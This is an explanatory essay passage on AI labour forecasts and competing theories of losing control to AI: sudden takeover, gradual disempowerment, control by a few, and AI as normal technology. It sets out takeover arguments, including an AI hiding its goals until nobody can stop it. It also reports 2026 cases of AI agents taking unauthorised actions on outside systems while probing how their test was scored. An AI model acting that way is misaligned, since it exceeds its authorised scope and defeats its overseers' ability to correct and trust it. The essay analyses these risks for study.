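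Employers expect little change soon. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while raising output by 0.8%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The paper first came out in February 2026, so neither group had seen the stronger models released since.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of when AI will be able to replace human work range from a few years to about a century away. Some of the best-known come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio,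 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI research.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | AI does any coding task of a leading AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others (2026) | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
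| AI Impacts (2023), question about tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026), experts | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023), question about occupations | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |

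The two AI Impacts dates show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet researchers in the same survey, with the same evidence, expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of surgeons and judges, and "task" of work done on a screen. Whatever the reason, the gap is three times as wide as the one between *AI 2027* and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

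The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median estimate of that was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a median implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science would continue without serious disruption, which excludes events such as a war over Taiwan's chip factories or a long pause in training.

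Some forecasters have also changed their minds. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that he was now thinking of a date around 2030. A year before the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the figure for tasks had been 2060. The 2023 survey is now old, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

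Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Going from tasks that take a person 16 hours to projects that take a year, or about 2,000 hours, requires seven doublings. That takes 28 months if horizons double every four months and 49 months if they double every seven. Starting from March 2026, when METR tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours, AI would complete half of such projects by mid-2028 at the faster rate or by spring 2030 at the slower rate.

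Forecasters would still partly disagree even if they used the same definition. The AI Futures Project expects the feedback loop in AI research to produce systems that can do most other work soon after AI has taken over coding. People who forecast later dates tend to expect slow experiments, missing data or the physical world to delay the later steps. The GitHub results favour the second group for now, since a 17-fold rise in code produced 30% more releases. This evidence would be weaker if releases began to catch up with the growth in code.

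None of the five dates in the table is a forecast of when AI will displace workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what machines could feasibly do, rather than whether they would be adopted. The early forecasters could therefore be right that AI will match the best professionals in 2030, even if most hospitals aren't using it by then. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects about 45% of businesses in its member states to be using AI by the end of the decade, up from 20.3% in 2025, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

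### A fast and a slow transition

In a fast transition, AI's ability spreads from coding to most office work within a few years, and regulators and employers stop requiring a person at each stage. In a slow one, ability may rise just as quickly, but review, permission and physical work still limit how fast work passes to AI. Published test scores would look similar in both cases at first, but hiring, prices and queues would differ.

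In a fast transition, a hospital would probably start with its easiest cases. Public insurers would agree to pay for scans that no radiologist had read, and the hospital would let AI report the normal ones alone. Long-standing vacancies for radiologists would disappear, and medical students would begin to avoid the specialty. Few doctors would lose their jobs in the first years, so a politician looking only at employment might miss the change. In a slow transition, the hospital would advertise for as many doctors as before. AI would take patients' histories and draft the notes, so each doctor would see more people in a day and waiting times would fall.

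If the transition were slow, a laboratory's list of untested ideas would keep growing, and its scientists would argue about which to try. If it were fast, the laboratory would send most of its experiments to an automated facility and take on fewer doctoral students, because the work of a student's first two years would take a weekend. New medicines would be a late sign of either, because trials take years. It would be better to track the number of promising candidates entering trials and the share that succeed.

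The first thing to check in a company is the age of the people it stops hiring. A slow transition would look like the current payroll records, which show fewer openings for 23-year-olds, steady work for their managers and no visible effect on earnings. In a fast transition, job losses would move up through the age groups as employers dismissed experienced staff as well as leaving junior posts unfilled, and finished products would multiply as quickly as drafts and code. The faint declines among workers in their early thirties could be the start of a fast transition, or remote work and a weak job market could again be the cause. If AI is the cause, the declines should deepen and spread to workers in their forties as the tools improve, including in jobs that people have to do in the office.

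## Would delegated work turn into control?

Researchers disagree about whether, and how, people who let AI do an institution's work would lose control of that institution. Some expect an AI to seize power. Others expect people to give power away gradually, and a third group expects a few people to take it using AI that obeys them. A fourth group expects AI to spread slowly while people stay in charge.

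*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways that the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over them (domination), weaken their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The paper also argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. For example, a patient can't control a surgeon's hands but can refuse the operation.

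### A sudden takeover

The argument for a sudden takeover has three premises. The first is that developers will build a system far more capable than people. The second is that it may have a goal nobody wants, because a system can combine high intelligence with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). The third is that almost any goal gives the system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help it achieve that goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). Such a system would have the motive and the ability to take power.

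In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) retells two thought experiments about delegated work turning into control. In one, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people so that they can't switch it off. In the other, which a well-known textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Each gain in computing power helps the system get more, so nothing in the process slows it down.

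Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without taking over any resources. This is weak evidence against the argument, since Claude evidently had enough computing power already. But the example suggests that a system can be very good at mathematics without trying to gain power.

Critics can dispute the second premise by arguing that the possibility of a dangerous goal doesn't make one likely, because developers choose what to train for and test the result. Defenders reply that developers reward behaviour in training without learning which goal produced it. A system with a dangerous goal would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in tests is limited evidence that a system's goals are safe.

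Critics also ask how software would get hold of money, factories and weapons. Delegation is part of the answer, because an AI that already ran payrolls, hospital supplies and power stations would have much of the access it needed before it tried to seize anything.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power permanently even if no AI tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems can't function without human participation. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so.

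In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Cafés sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. If AI did their jobs, most of their income would go elsewhere, and companies would produce for whoever received it.

People might still live comfortably on investments or state benefits but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so rising pay in the early years, like that of radiologists, isn't evidence against the theory.

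Until now, culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of the culture, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model adopt the character. The harm was small, and people could still correct it. Developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

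States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Governments that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that depends on taxes from AI companies. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to act against a crowd, and machines that replaced them might obey. Some oil states don't fit the pattern, such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so countries with strong institutions may be safer than the theory suggests.

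One remedy is to tax AI and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government can pressure citizens who depend on its payments, and they can't push back by withholding taxes. People would then rely more on their votes, which politicians would have less reason to respect.

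This reply shows that democracy would be under strain, but not that it would fail. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians still court them because they vote. However, workers fund those pensions through their taxes and expect to draw pensions themselves, so democracy would face a harder test in a country where hardly anyone worked.

### Accumulating damage

Kasirzadeh also expects gradual change, but in her account it ends in a sudden collapse. She argues that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until one shock causes damage it can't repair. Her two main premises are that economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so trouble in one spreads to the rest, and that each harm reduces their ability to absorb the next.

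In her scenario, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home can't respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

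Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that could be rich and orderly even as people lost their influence, while the world Kasirzadeh describes visibly collapses. In her account, governments would need to watch how harms in different sectors combine. A bank regulator that saw only fraud and an election authority that saw only fake videos could both miss the growing danger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. She gives a reason why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and money.

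### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticises both gradual theories for leaving out how societies fight back. He argues that they describe feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and that they treat the public as onlookers. In his view, new technology usually produces conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same from 1830 to 1834. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI.

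Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome. People act on what they believe a technology will do, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Those beliefs can turn into organised movements, and countries can respond differently. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, which could happen before the AI arrives.

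The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, human oversight and stronger democratic processes, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But neither theory explains who would organise against AI, or when they would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors would replace those who held out, and that AI would help governments stop protests before they grew. Jedlička's own examples partly support this, because the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. He also admits that a suppressed revolt can strengthen those already in power.

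Resistance also depends on people noticing a loss and minding it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, adopt values that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

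In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain the increase. These results suggest that some people would welcome what the theorists fear. But the researchers mostly measured potential for harm and saw only single conversations. Two of them also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not entirely independent of the theory.

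### Control by a few people

AI could also give a small group control over everyone else. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to cooperate. Even a dictator needs guards, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse, leak or rebel. If AI could do their work, whoever commanded it would no longer need them. A few companies and governments already control the most capable systems.

Making AI follow instructions more reliably would reduce the risk that it disobeys people and takes over. But it could increase the risk that a few people take control, since they would need AI that obeys them. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may like AI officials because, if successfully controlled, they don't build up their own power or challenge orders on principle.

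The loss of people who can refuse orders matters most with weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for human disobedience. A state could build a system that refused certain orders, but it might hesitate if it thought its rivals would not do the same.

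The few at the top might not keep their power, though. They would depend on AI for their information, like the managers in Gates's example who approve plans from a one-page memo. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Even if this is true, it offers little comfort to everyone else. A group could abolish elections in the first year and still lose control to its own machines after twenty. The landowners also lost power to other people, who needed workers and eventually had to give them the vote.

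### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI if they treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In a September 2025 summary in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that AI affects society when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. Products, habits, organisations and laws all have to change first, and each change gives people a chance to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first making its goals match their own.

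In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. If they are right, control would be a source of work for people as well as a cost that employers try to cut.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which spend longer on a question, as evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. People had been slow to change their habits, and OpenAI got around that by making the choice for them. A hospital or bank would be harder to change this way, but its software suppliers could still switch on AI features without asking each employee.

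In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that slow early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since the early years of a very unusual technology could look much the same. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed AI that improves itself. They replied that self-improvement wouldn't remove the outside limits, but acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a small step in that direction.

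People could also lose control slowly. In *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggests that chief executives could hand much of their strategy to narrow AI tools, even without human-level AI. Much cruder software has already had authority over welfare claimants and delivery couriers. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their view is partly advice, since slow adoption gives people time to set rules but they have to use that time.

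Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes the prediction less plausible but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

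### The events of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on outside organisations' systems. METR thought the agents in the best-known case were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, which is a narrow aim and not a plan to seize power. Their behaviour still fits the third premise of the takeover argument, because they went further than anyone intended in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

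The companies that own AI systems could still pause training and hold back releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training in August and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both companies accepted delays while competing hard with each other, so competition does not always prevent a pause. But the delays were short, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

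Employees and executives called for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The US government declined to impose limits. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he signed with six technology companies in September is voluntary.

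The calls for a slower pace support Jedlička's claim that people react before the most powerful AI arrives, but they didn't produce a binding limit. The pauses also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can intervene before deployment. They fit the theory of control by a few at least as well, because a handful of executives decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

### What would tell the views apart

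The four views agree on much of what would happen in the next few years, including better models, more delegation and some accidents. They differ on who would hold power afterwards and on whether AI would still obey.

| View | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A highly capable AI resists correction and takes power quickly, against the wishes of everyone, including its owners | Far more capable systems keep accepting correction when they have a real chance to avoid it |
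| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence although the AI does its assigned work and nobody planned the result | AI does most of the work for many years, and voters still win changes that are costly to its owners |
| Control by a few | AI stays obedient, and its commanders can ignore their staff, courts and voters | The companies and governments with the best AI keep losing cases and elections, and comply |
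| Normal technology | Important decisions pass to AI slowly, even after a large jump in ability, and people keep the power to reverse them | Hospitals, banks and ministries hand over important decisions within a few years and can't take them back |

No current observation can settle the question. People who expect AI to seize control can say that a well-behaved system is waiting for its chance, and Kulveit and colleagues' theory is mostly about a time when AI has replaced far more labour than it has today. The normal-technology view is easier to test soon, because it includes claims about AI adoption as well as about the distant future.

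All four views depend on predictions about society, and past forecasts give another reason to be cautious about such predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor think that his technical predictions were remarkably accurate but that he got the social effects largely wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

Researchers can measure the slow changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws become. The number of decisions alone could mislead, because a company may let AI set a million prices and still control its pricing. It would also help to record how often people reverse AI's decisions, and what happens when they try.

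### Why delegation is hard to reverse

The pauses of 2026 mostly affected training and unreleased models. Stopping a model that no hospital uses is easier than withdrawing one that thousands rely on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. Whether delegation turns into a permanent loss of control therefore depends on the obstacles to taking the work back.

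One obstacle is lost skill. Doctors may get worse at finding growths unaided after working with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect some skills to decline before AI takes over the work. Students won't spend years learning a job they expect to disappear, and employers won't pay to train them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who are repeatedly left out of decisions also lose the standing to challenge them. This argument has no data behind it, but it is plausible, since an official who hasn't decided a case in ten years will find it hard to persuade a minister that the software is wrong.

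People can lose some skills without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. People most need to keep the skills that let them notice a bad result and decide what to do instead. A bank could let its staff forget how to process a loan by hand, but some of them should still be able to tell when a loan is unfair.

Staff who have left are slow to replace. Suppose radiologists work for 30 years after nine years of training, and a country stops admitting trainees for ten years. Those already in training continue to qualify, so the workforce hardly shrinks at first. Nineteen years after admissions stopped, it is a third smaller, and nine-tenths of that loss comes after the country has started training people again. A government that waits for a visible shortage will therefore act many years too late. It could bring some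 people out of retirement or recruit abroad, but other countries might be short of radiologists for the same reason.

An organisation may also come to depend on its AI supplier. Once it has rebuilt its records and routines around one system, changing to another means rebuilding them again. The supplier can raise prices or replace the model, and the customer may have to accept it. Jedlička compares this lock-in to railway gauges. Britain needed an act of Parliament in 1846 to settle a dispute between rival track widths, and the United States had more than twenty widths before the Civil War. Open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, reduce dependence on one company but not on AI itself.

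Competition can stop an organisation from taking work back from AI, even if it has kept its skills, its staff and a choice of suppliers. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 10 if both keep human review, and 8 if both drop it, because errors then cost them money. If only one drops it, that company makes 12 and the other makes 5. Each company makes more by dropping review whatever the other does, earning 12 instead of 10 if the other keeps it and 8 instead of 5 if the other drops it. So both drop it, and each makes 8 instead of 10.

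A fine of 4 for dropping review would solve the problem, because each company would then do better by keeping review in both cases (10 against 8, and 5 against 4). A voluntary accord has no such fine. The companies could promise each other to keep review, but each would expect to gain by breaking the promise if it thought nobody would find out.

Governments face the same problem with each other, and no one can fine them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. The adversaries would presumably ask for the same, and each side would need a way to check that the people in control on the other side could still say no.
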